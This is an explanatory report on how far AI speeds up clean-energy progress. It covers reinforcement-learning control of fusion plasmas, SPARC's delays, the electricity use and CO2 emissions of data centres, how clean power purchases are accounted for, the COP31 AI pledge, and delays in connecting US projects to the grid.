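Researchers could run the experiment that the withdrawn paper described. A funder would set a specification, such as a solid electrolyte with a given conductivity, cost and lifetime, and randomly assign laboratories to work with or without AI. Both groups would need the same budget, the same robots and access to conventional DFT. Otherwise, the measured effect of AI would include the effect of better equipment. An independent laboratory would then test the best materials without knowing which group had made them. The main result would be the time to the first material that met the whole specification.

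A cheaper trial could compare individual candidates. Experienced chemists and an AI system would each choose compounds from the same list, and an automated laboratory would make them in random order. If 10% of the chemists' choices and 20% of the AI's passed a performance test, the trial would need about 200 candidates from each to detect the difference reliably. The A-Lab can process 100–200 samples a day, so making the candidates might take weeks, even with several attempts per compound, and testing them in devices would take longer.

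To learn whether faster laboratory work brings materials to market sooner, someone also has to follow the candidates for years. A public register could record when a team predicted each material, first made it, had an outside group confirm it, tested it in a device, opened a pilot plant and sold the first tonne. It would have to include failures, since a list of successes makes any method look fast. Comparing the time between these steps with that for materials found without AI would show which stages had become shorter. Lithium cobalt oxide took eleven years to go from its first demonstration in a battery to commercial sale. An electrode material found with AI that took four would be encouraging, but a few dozen such cases would be much harder to attribute to luck.

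## Does AI control bring fusion power closer?

AI has advanced further in practical tests for fusion than for new battery materials. Neural networks have controlled the magnets of at least five experimental fusion machines, in some tests about as accurately as the standard software. But control problems do not appear to have caused the delays in fusion power so far. Even if fusion companies meet their own target dates, fusion will supply very little electricity by 2035.

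### What a tokamak has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most designs for power plants use two heavy forms of hydrogen:

deuterium + tritium → helium (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

The neutron carries 80% of the energy. A power plant would stop the neutrons in a thick layer around the chamber and use the heat to make electricity.

The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million °C, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. No solid container could hold it, but magnetic fields can. A tokamak, the most studied type of fusion machine, has a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnet coils. The coils and a current in the plasma create the field that keeps the plasma away from the walls.

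A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts up or down, the magnetic forces push it further in the same direction:

drift after time t = initial drift × e^(γt)

In one test described below, the growth rate γ was about 1,400 per second, so a drift of 1 millimetre would become 1 centimetre in 1.6 milliseconds. A computer therefore has to adjust the coils thousands of times a second. If it loses control, the plasma can hit the wall and collapse. A sudden collapse, called a disruption, can damage the wall of a large machine and put severe forces on its structure.

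### Why energy gain is not yet electricity

Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that reaches the plasma. Only one machine, the US National Ignition Facility, has exceeded a Q of 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The facility uses lasers instead of magnets. In December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15, a gain of 1.5, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

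A power plant has to cover all such losses. The table shows a hypothetical plant that puts 50 MW of heat into its plasma. Its heating systems draw 125 MW of electricity, and its magnets, pumps and cooling use another 50 MW. The plant converts 40% of its total heat into electricity.

| Q | Fusion power (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Electricity used (MW) | Net electricity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
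| 1 | 50 | 40 | 175 | −135 |
| 10 | 500 | 220 | 175 | +45 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 520 | 175 | +345 |

This plant would need a Q of nearly 8 just to power itself.

### Learning to control a plasma in a simulator

Conventional control systems use one program to estimate the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors and others to correct its position, shape and current with formulas that engineers tune. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) write in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that these systems usually work well but take a lot of effort to adapt to a new plasma shape. Their team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced the conventional system with a single neural network on TCV, a Swiss research tokamak with a chamber 1.5 metres high.

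The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. At each step it took in simulated sensor readings and set the voltages for 19 coils. The training software scored how well the plasma met each goal, such as the right shape or current, from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into one reward. If the plasma crossed a safety limit, the run ended with a large penalty. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

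A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so the team varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between runs, and added sensor noise and delays, to train the network on a range of plasmas. The network also had to be small, because it had only 50 microseconds to calculate each set of voltages on TCV. A larger second network evaluated the first one's output during training but wasn't needed on the machine.

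On TCV, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network, which the team had not tuned further. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 0.6 kiloamperes in its current, well within the goals of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. The method also controlled the very tall plasma with the growth rate of 1,400 per second, and held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues thought that existing methods could probably have done this too, but only with a lot of work. The main benefit they showed was therefore faster controller design, though they didn't measure the time saved.

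### Steering around an instability

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses tearing instability, a leading cause of disruptions. In a tearing instability, the nested magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break, and energy escapes. Higher pressure produces more fusion but tends to make tearing more likely.

The team worked at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their training environment was a model that predicted the plasma's pressure and its "tearability", the likelihood of a tearing instability, 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was:

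- R = β, if T < k
- R = k − T, otherwise

Here β is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T is the tearability, and k is the highest acceptable risk. The controller adjusted the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma.

In a comparison run, a conventional controller held β at 2.3, a tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. AI controllers with k set to 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma stable until the planned end of the main phase. The most cautious one, with k at 0.2, failed. When an instability developed, it had already cut the beams to the minimum that operators allowed and could not reduce them further. Seo and colleagues call the work a "proof-of-concept study", which is fair because the comparison of settings rests on one run each.

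### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have now demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning on TCV, DIII-D and three Chinese machines (EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U), according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026).

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues replaced the standard shape controller at DIII-D with a neural network that took less than 24 hours to train on a small computer cluster (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025). The first versions let the plasma's outer edge move closer to the wall when the heating was stronger than in training. After the team changed how it simulated the plasma's temperature and density, new versions kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre.

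*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI controller with a conventional one on seven plasma shots, or single runs. The conventional controller ran for 100 milliseconds, then the AI ran for the next 100. Both typically kept the plasma's height within 1–5 millimetres of the target, and the AI used less coil voltage every time. In a shot where the AI stayed in control while operators reduced the current, it became visibly less accurate.

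Preventing disruptions matters more than millimetre improvements in accuracy. In an earlier series of 251 shots on EXL-50U, 38% ended in a disruption, mostly because the plasma moved vertically out of control. The AI trials were too short and too few to show whether AI control would lower that rate.

*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) addresses disruptions during shutdown, when the plasma often passes close to several stability limits. The team trained a model that combines physics equations with neural networks on 311 past shutdowns, only five of them from high-performance plasmas. The model could simulate about 10,000 shutdowns a second on one chip, fast enough for reinforcement learning to search for a safe shutdown sequence in advance. Engineers then programmed the sequence into TCV's ordinary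 control system.

After some early trials, five high-performance shots in a row ended at low current and energy. Both attempts at a 20% higher current also succeeded, although the model had no data on shutdowns at that current. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the experiment had only nine shots. Five successes in a row are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Still, planning shutdowns in advance may suit the first large machines better than giving a neural network direct control, because engineers can check the plan before it is used.

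The evidence for still larger machines comes from simulation. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained one network to control both the energy and the magnetic stability of a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. The network kept working when they changed the physics model or gave it a false energy reading. But they fixed the shape of the density profile in advance and left out the delays of real heating systems and magnets.

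### DeepMind's work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an MIT spinoff, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, formalizing joint work that had begun four years earlier, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025).

The partnership is based on TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, which Choi and colleagues also used. Detailed simulations of how heat leaks out of a plasma are slow, so TORAX can use neural networks that imitate them. CFS says in *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* that it previously had to combine programs in several languages. The partners plan to use AI to search for good ways to run SPARC before it starts. They are also exploring whether AI could help control the machine in real time and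 spread the heat that reaches its walls.

These are plans, and CFS gives no figure for the time they might save. They also come too late to have shaped much of SPARC's hardware. If AI speeds up SPARC, it will probably do so by reducing the number of shots physicists need to find a good way to operate it.

### SPARC's schedule

SPARC is running late. In 2021, when CFS raised $1.8 billion, it expected the machine to show a net energy gain by 2025. By late 2024, it was planning for a first plasma in 2026 and a net energy gain (Q above 1) in 2027. In October 2025, Axios reported that SPARC would be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Fortune reported that it would be nearly complete by the end of 2026 and produce its first plasma in 2027.

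In August 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) chief executive Bob Mumgaard said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Shankland, who works for CFS, wrote that month that operation would start "in coming months". First plasma is only a low-power test, and reaching net gain (Q above 1) will take a series of stronger shots after that. The expected date for net gain has therefore slipped by at least two years since 2021. Better plasma control could not have prevented that delay, because the company was still building the machine.

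### What else a power plant needs

SPARC will not generate electricity. CFS plans to generate power with a larger plant called ARC, but the company will first have to solve several problems that don't arise in short experiments.

| Need | Why it is hard | Demonstrated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control | A plant must run for months with hardly any disruptions | Good control in experiments lasting seconds or less |
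| Materials that survive neutrons | Neutrons make metals brittle, swollen and radioactive | None in a fusion machine |
| Tritium breeding | The plant must make its own fuel from lithium | None in a working system |
| Heat removal | Escaping plasma concentrates heat on small areas of the wall | Networks on TCV have held plasma shapes that spread it |
| Magnets | They must produce very strong fields for years | None shown; CFS relied on prototypes and tests |
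| Licensing | Regulators need evidence about radiation and tritium | None shown |
| Competitive cost | Solar, wind and batteries keep getting cheaper | None shown |

Materials may take longest to test. No existing facility can bombard samples with fusion neutrons at the intensity of a power plant, although Spain is building one near Granada that is meant to come closer. AI can suggest alloys and speed up calculations of radiation damage, but researchers still have to expose the metal to neutrons for years.

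A plant with 1 GW of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation, around twice the world's civilian stock. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make a new tritium nucleus by hitting lithium. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add materials such as beryllium or lead that release extra neutrons. Nobody has yet run a complete tritium-breeding system on a fusion machine.

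### Was control holding fusion back?

Shankland quotes CFS's chief science officer as saying that plasma experts who reviewed early plans for SPARC thought it could exceed a Q of 1 if CFS could build the magnets. CFS has an interest in making the physics sound settled, but it did spend years on the magnets before announcing its partnership with DeepMind, which fits this account.

Disruptions can also become rarer without AI. At JET, a large European tokamak that has since closed, better operating methods reduced the share of shots that disrupted from about 15% to below 4%, according to a survey cited by Xing and colleagues.

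However, control gets harder as machines become more powerful. In a later JET campaign, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of disrupted pulses from roughly 20% to 50%, Wang and colleagues report. Even a rate of 4% would be far too high for a power plant. A plant running 15-minute pulses all year would have about 35,000 pulses, so a 4% rate would mean about 1,400 disruptions. Seo and colleagues warn that just a few could do irreversible damage to ITER's inner wall.

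Control was probably not the main obstacle to building SPARC, but it could become one of the main obstacles to running ARC. AI may already be helping fusion more by bringing in money than by improving control. AI's demand for electricity worries climate campaigners, but it also gives fusion companies rich customers. Google and Nvidia have invested in CFS, and Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from the first ARC plant.

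### Fusion's dates and the climate's

CFS expects ARC to deliver power in the early 2030s, although the company's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* describes only a "preconceptual design". TAE, which does not use a tokamak, plans to start construction in late 2026 and produce fusion power in 2031, according to *Da Vinci is moving from blueprint towards build* (2026). Helion, which does not use a tokamak either, says it will supply Microsoft with power by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). ITER plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039 and will never generate electricity.

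Trabish reports that experts disagree about how soon fusion could become commercial. Given SPARC's delays and the untested parts in the table, a first plant in the mid-2030s would be a good result, and the 2040s are just as plausible.

Suppose, optimistically, that a 400 MW fusion plant opens in 2033 and runs 90% of the time, and that fusion capacity then doubles every two years, which is faster than solar power has grown over the past decade. If it replaced gas power, fusion would avoid about 2.5 Mt of CO2 in 2035. The emissions gap between national pledges and UNEP's path for that year is about 7,000 times as large.

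On the same assumptions, fusion capacity would reach about 145 GW by 2050. If AI had brought the whole process forward by two years, it would be 290 GW, and the extra plants could avoid around 450 Mt of emissions a year by replacing gas. This is the best argument for using AI in fusion, because the extra capacity from a small head start grows as the industry expands. But if other clean sources have replaced most gas plants by then, the benefit will be much smaller. Sterman's simulation of cheaper nuclear power showed the same problem.

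### Milestones to watch

A Q above 1 in SPARC by the end of 2027 would show that CFS's latest schedule was realistic, and a Q near 10, which CFS designed the machine to reach, would make ARC much more credible. Neither result would settle the questions about materials and fuel. The most important evidence on those would be wall components that last for years under fusion neutrons and a lithium system that makes more tritium than the plasma burns. After that, a plant would have to deliver net electricity for months at a price customers would pay without a subsidy.

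To find out what AI adds, physicists could randomly assign similar shots to an AI or a conventional controller and count the disruptions. If the conventional rate were 38%, as in the earlier series on EXL-50U, about 85 full-length shots with each controller would probably be enough to detect a halving. Physicists could repeat the comparison at higher power on SPARC, starting at currents low enough that a disruption would do little damage. If the AI also reduced the number of shots needed to reach a given Q, they could estimate how many months it had saved.

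## How much electricity and carbon does AI itself add?

Fusion will come too late to power this decade's data centres, so they run on today's grids and any power plants their owners can build quickly. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. Use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%.

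Even the figures for past years are estimates, because most operators don't publish how much electricity each site uses. The UN University's total for 2025, 448 TWh, is about 8% lower than the IEA's.

Much of this electricity goes to video streaming, banking and other computing that has little to do with AI, but the growth rates can be used to estimate an upper limit on AI's share. If data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 after growing by 17%, their use rose by about 70 TWh. Unless other data centres cut their use, AI-focused ones added no more than that. Their use grew by 50%, so they used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. This is only a rough limit on AI's share, because ordinary data centres also run AI models.

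### Why efficiency has not stopped the growth

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time. If simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

But people are also using AI more, and for tasks that need more energy. The main providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. Generating a video, or having an agent work on a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

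A small share of heavy tasks can outweigh the efficiency gain. Suppose a company handles a million simple queries in the first year, at one unit of energy each. In the second year, a simple query needs only 0.1 units, but the company handles three million tasks, and 1% of them are agent tasks that need 500 times as much energy as a simple query, or 50 units each. The simple queries now use about 300,000 units and the agent tasks 1.5 million, so total energy use rises by 80%.

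Greater efficiency is also part of the reason for the growth. If AI still used as much energy per query as it did a few years ago, many agent tasks would be too expensive to sell. Because of this rebound effect, falling energy use per query is a poor guide to total demand.

Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. The agency says shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections make the fastest growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand could be higher after that.

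### From electricity to tonnes of CO2

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

emissions = electricity used × carbon intensity of the electricity

Carbon intensity is the CO2 emitted per unit of electricity. One TWh is a million MWh, so at a carbon intensity of 0.4 tonnes per MWh, generating one TWh emits 0.4 million tonnes of CO2.

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030 and that their emissions would double to around 350 Mt by 2035, which implies about 175 Mt today. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects slightly higher demand, about 1,000 TWh in 2030, and a 70% rise in emissions by then, which would bring them to roughly 300 Mt from a base of 175 Mt. The two projections are compatible if emissions rise quickly until 2030 and more slowly afterwards,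 as cleaner grids offset more of the extra demand.

Data centres' carbon emissions depend heavily on the grid that powers them. *From Gigabytes to Gigatons* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates that China's data centres used 157.4 TWh of electricity in 2023 and caused 96.3 Mt of CO2, based on an inventory of sites and a model of the national grid.

| Data centres | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (Mt) | Tonnes per MWh | Source |
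|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 448 | 189 | 0.42 | UN University |
| World, 2025 | 485 | About 175 | 0.36 | IEA |
| World, 2030 | About 1,000 | About 300 | 0.30 | IEA, in Kitson |
| China, 2023 | 157.4 | 96.3 | 0.61 | Jin and colleagues |

The UN University estimates less electricity use than the IEA but more CO2, so the two must assume different mixes of power plants. Even the electricity use of China's data centres is uncertain. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that they used about a quarter of the 415 TWh consumed by data centres worldwide in 2024. That is roughly 100 TWh, a third less than Jin and colleagues found for 2023.

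In the past, cleaner grids have not offset the growth in data centres' electricity use. Between 2006 and 2023, electricity use by China's data centres grew 29-fold and their emissions grew 23-fold.

By the IEA's figures, data centres cause just under 0.5% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions today. The 350 Mt projected for 2035 would be about 0.9% of today's total and about 2% of emissions from electricity. This share is small, but it would grow over a decade in which total emissions need to fall by almost half.

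### The 403 largest US data centres

In November 2026, a Harvard team published the first site-by-site estimate of the energy use and carbon emissions of the largest US data centres (Dominici 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*). There is no public list of these "hyperscale" centres, so the researchers compiled one of 403 sites and checked each against satellite images. They could not see how heavily each centre was used, so they modelled a range of usage levels for May 2024 to April 2025. They then used government data on the power plants in each regional grid to estimate each site's CO2 emissions.

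The 403 centres used 68–99 TWh of electricity and caused 21–31 Mt of CO2 emissions. The central estimate of 25.7 Mt is about as much as Denmark emits. Fossil fuels, mostly gas, supplied 54% of the electricity. Virginia has 142 of the centres, which use about a quarter of the electricity.

Dominici told the Associated Press that the central estimate is two to three times what earlier studies had found (*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, AP article carried by WGAU, 2026). But the last peer-reviewed estimate, 10.5 Mt, used data from 2018, so much of the difference may be real growth since then. Outside experts told the AP that modelling was a reasonable approach, given how little the companies disclose.

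The study does not isolate AI, because these centres also run ordinary cloud services. It leaves out smaller data centres. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that all US data centres used roughly 180 TWh in 2024, more than twice the study's central figure of 82 TWh.

The researchers gave each site the average emissions of its regional grid, so a unit of electricity in Wyoming carries more than twice as much carbon as one in Oregon, which has a lot of hydropower. But the emissions a new data centre adds may differ from that average. Suppose a new data centre uses 1 TWh a year on a grid that averages 0.15 tonnes per MWh. The average method assigns it 150,000 tonnes. If the region's dams already generate as much power as their water allows, gas plants will have to supply the new demand, and emissions will rise by about 400,000 tonnes.

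The total has probably risen since the study period ended in April 2025. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that new AI servers in the US could add 24–44 Mt of CO2e a year between 2024 and 2030. Even the low end is close to the Harvard study's total for all 403 centres.

### Gas in the US, coal in China

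Kitson reports IEA projections that, by 2030, natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the US, coal nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables around 70% for data centres in the European Union.

Take a 100 MW data centre that runs at full power all year. With 60% of its electricity from gas, it would cause at least 210,000 tonnes of CO2. With half from coal, it would cause at least 390,000. In the EU it would cause about 105,000 tonnes if gas supplied everything that renewables did not, and less if nuclear plants supplied some of it. (These figures assume 0.4 tonnes per MWh for gas and 0.9 for coal.)

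Some US developers plan to build gas plants next to their data centres rather than wait years for a grid connection. The IEA tracks these projects by satellite and has found that land clearing or construction has started at about a fifth of them. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. A reliable on-site plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, because AI computing can make power use swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second and there is no grid to supply backup power when a turbine fails.

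That spare capacity limits the plants' average output. If they average 60% of full output and emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, 15–27 GW of plants would emit about 30–60 Mt a year, equal to 10–20% of the emissions the IEA expects from all data centres in 2030. Emissions could be higher, because small turbines and engines burn more fuel per MWh than a large modern gas plant, or lower, because turbines are scarce and many of the projects may never be built.

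Power companies are planning far more gas than this, with over 100 GW of new plants announced in the US, according to the German broadcaster DW. Running at half of full output, 100 GW of gas plants would emit about 175 Mt of CO2 a year, as much as the IEA's figures imply for all the world's data centres today. Not all of these plants will serve data centres, and some would replace dirtier coal plants. But a gas plant can run for decades, and its owners will still want to sell its power if demand for AI turns out lower than they expect.

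### Chips, servers and buildings

The projections above count only electricity. Building and equipping a data centre also causes emissions, called embodied emissions, which come from the concrete and steel in the building and above all from the factories that make the chips.

Vanderbauwhede's *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* adds emissions from manufacturing and construction to the IEA's scenarios for data centre growth. The total is between 350 and 1,250 Mt a year in 2035. The low end matches the IEA's central projection for electricity alone. The high end comes from the fastest-growing scenario, in which data centres use about 1,750 TWh. At the UN University's carbon intensity of 0.42 tonnes per MWh, falling by 2.5% a year, this much electricity would cause about 570 Mt, so roughly half of the high-end total would come from manufacturing and construction.

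A server's embodied emissions per year depend heavily on how long it is used. If making one emits six tonnes, that is two tonnes a year over three years, or four if the owner replaces it after 18 months. Vanderbauwhede assumes three years and calls this conservative, because companies replace AI servers sooner. But companies often move older chips to less demanding work, and a longer life would lower the estimate.

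The article also warns that emissions from AI data centres could in the worst case use up the world's entire CO2 budget by 2040. That would require the industry to build everything in its most ambitious plans, which the IEA's evidence on bottlenecks makes unlikely. The analysis of embodied emissions is more useful, because a company still causes these emissions when it runs its data centres entirely on clean power. The IEA's figure of 350 Mt therefore probably understates the total emissions data centres cause, but chip makers and data centre owners mostly don't publish the data needed to work out by how much.

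### Two figures for the same electricity

Large technology companies report the emissions from their electricity in two ways, according to Computing's *Built at any cost*. The location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure is based on the electricity the company has bought under contract, so buying clean power lowers it.

Suppose a data centre uses a million MWh on a grid that emits 0.35 tonnes per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 350,000 tonnes. If the company signs contracts for 900,000 MWh of solar power, its market-based emissions include only the remaining 100,000 MWh and come to 35,000 tonnes, although the data centre draws the same electricity from the same grid.

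The companies' own reports from recent years show how wide the gap can be.

| Company and year | Location-based (Mt) | Market-based (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | About 11 | About 3 |
| Microsoft, financial year 2024 | About 10 | About 0.3 |
| Meta, 2022 | About 4 | Less than 0.001 |

Amazon's market-based emissions for 2024 were about 2.8 Mt. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which applied regional grid averages to about 6,700 data centres worldwide, names Amazon's cloud business as the industry's largest emitter. Amazon's location-based emissions are therefore probably higher than Google's or Microsoft's.

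The market-based figures can stay flat or fall while electricity use rises sharply. The advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation calculates that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025, WGAU reports. That would be about 50% a year, well above the 27% that Google reported for its data centres in 2024. The number needs checking, but the rise itself is not in dispute. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* found that none of the companies it analysed could say unequivocally that it had cut its emissions on any plausible measure.

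Amazon has a new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). It could meet this target and still emit more from electricity than in 2019 if its electricity use grows to more than about 2.9 times the 2019 level. Amazon also says it will reach net-zero emissions by 2040.

### What a clean power purchase proves

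A certificate for a MWh of solar power proves that a solar farm generated it and that no other buyer can claim it, but not that the buyer's data centre ran on solar power. A data centre runs around the clock, while a solar farm that matches its annual use produces a surplus at noon and nothing at midnight, when gas or coal plants may be supplying its power. Google buys enough clean electricity to match its annual use, but when it compared supply and demand hour by hour on each grid, clean power covered only about 66% of its use in 2024.

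A certificate also doesn't show that the purchase caused anything to be built. If a company buys certificates from a dam that has run since the 1960s, the dam produces the same electricity as before and emissions don't change. A fifteen-year contract that a developer signs before construction is much better evidence, because banks often won't lend for a wind or solar farm without a guaranteed buyer. Even then, the farm might have been built anyway with another buyer, especially in a region with plenty of demand for cheap solar power. DW also points out that green electricity used by data centres leaves less for transport and heavy industry.

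The market-based method can also understate the benefit of buying clean power. If a company with a data centre on a fairly clean grid pays for a new solar farm in a coal-heavy region, the farm may avoid more CO2 than the data centre causes. Neither figure shows this, because neither compares emissions with and without the purchase.

The location-based figure is the better starting point for estimating how much carbon data centres add. Because it excludes electricity contracts, it avoids counting carbon savings that nobody has shown, but it also leaves out savings from contracts that did get a plant built.

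### Does data centre money build clean power?

The industry replies that its money pays for clean technologies that others will later use. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, says AI is becoming an "energy maker" as well as an energy taker.

Technology companies accounted for around 40% of the renewable power that companies contracted to buy in 2025, according to the IEA. Agreements between data centre operators and developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in April 2026. One data centre operator signed up for a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous largest. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

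If developers built all 45 GW of small reactors and ran them 90% of the time, the reactors would produce about 355 TWh a year, more than a third of what data centres will use in 2030. But buyers can withdraw from the agreements if a reactor is late or too expensive, and no data centre yet gets power from a small reactor built for it.

The results from working plants are more limited. A geothermal plant in Nevada, built by the start-up Fervo with Google's support, has supplied the grid since late 2023. It showed that a drilling method from the shale gas industry can work for geothermal power, but its capacity is only 3.5 MW, a small fraction of what one large data centre needs. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is preparing to restart. Many of the wind and solar farms under contract are already running because they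 take only a few years to build, but their cheap power is also the most likely to have found another buyer.

The argument is therefore strongest for geothermal and long-duration storage, where there is the least evidence of results. Few other buyers will pay extra for these technologies, and early orders bring down the price of a new technology, as they did for solar modules. If data centres provide those orders, the benefit could spread far beyond the data centres themselves.

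The same money is also speeding up gas power. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and investors now link the share prices of turbine makers, and of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups, to AI. A fair test would compare the annual output, in GWh, of the clean and fossil plants that data centre contracts have brought into operation.

### The clean AI pledge at COP31

Governments took up the issue at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. The conference's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* asks countries, companies and other organisations to power data centres with more low-emission energy, buy and manage AI responsibly, support reporting on AI's environmental effects, and finance AI for climate action, especially in poorer countries.

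The pledge is voluntary and states that it creates "no new obligations". It sets no figure for clean power and no limit on emissions. Countries can tick further commitments in an annex, such as asking AI providers to disclose their energy use or requiring AI infrastructure to run on low-emission power. However, they only have to work towards these "progressively". Signatories will review their collective progress at the annual climate conference until 2030.

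The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the pledge with the Turkish hosts and describes the commitments as "measurable actions" (ITU, 2026). For now, though, a signatory could double its emissions and still keep the pledge. The agency's new guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact could help make the commitments measurable.

Few of the most important organisations have joined the pledge, which had 90 endorsements at its launch, including nine countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants*. South Korea was the only sizeable user of AI among the countries, and Alibaba was the only large technology company to join. The US government did not attend the conference. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia did not respond to questions. The ITU is still talking to the large companies and will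 keep the pledge open for signatures until the next conference.

At the launch, Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said of AI that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," WGAU reports. The World Resources Institute had called for accountability in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), when the hosts published the text three weeks earlier. The annex's disclosure commitments are the most promising part of the pledge for accountability, if countries with many data centres adopt them.

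### Disclosures that would narrow the range

Estimates of data centres' electricity use would improve most if operators reported yearly meter readings for each large site. For the 403 US centres, the readings would replace the range of 68–99 TWh with a single number, and for China they would settle a disagreement of around 50 TWh. Operators already have the readings, because power companies bill them for the electricity. Sites with their own gas plants would also have to report the fuel they burn, which doesn't appear on an electricity bill.

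Operators could report how much of each site's electricity goes to AI chips, to separate AI's use from that of other computing. AI companies could report the average energy per task for text, video and agents, and the number of tasks of each kind. Energy per task is almost no help in estimating the total without the number of tasks.

A company could list each clean power plant it has a contract with, including its location, when it started operating and whether the contract came before construction began. Hourly figures for the plant's output and the data centre's demand would show how often the two coincide. Researchers could then estimate how the purchases changed what other power plants burned, instead of choosing between emissions figures of 10 Mt and 0.3 Mt for the same company.

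Estimating embodied emissions requires data from further up the supply chain. Chip makers would have to publish the emissions from making each type of AI chip, and data centre owners would have to publish how many servers they install and retire each year. The retirement figures would cost almost nothing to collect and would show whether a server lasts 18 months, three years or longer.

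## Which delays can AI shorten, and which lie outside its reach?

A large data centre can open two or three years after its owner decides to build it. The wind or solar farm that could power it often takes five years or more, although putting up the turbines or panels takes only one or two. The rest of the time goes on permits, grid studies, equipment orders and finance. AI has begun to speed up the paperwork, and it cuts the time needed for a few tasks by more than half. But nobody has yet shown that it brought a power project into operation sooner.

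### From proposal to operation

The developer of a US solar farm first secures land, then applies for permits and a grid connection. The grid operator studies what new equipment the plant would require and who should pay for it. Projects going through these studies make up the connection queue (Berkeley Lab, *Queued Up*, 2025). Banks usually lend for construction only once the developer has the permits, a connection agreement and a buyer for the electricity.

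US projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had joined the grid connection queue a median of 4.8 years earlier, down from 5.5 years for projects finished in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In 2005 the median time in the queue was 20 months, according to the business association Advanced Energy United (2026). At the end of June 2026, projects with 1,919 GW of capacity were still waiting, roughly one and a half times the capacity of all US power plants now running. Most of them will drop out. According to Berkeley Lab research cited in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from 'inefficient' US grid queues*, 80% of projects withdraw.

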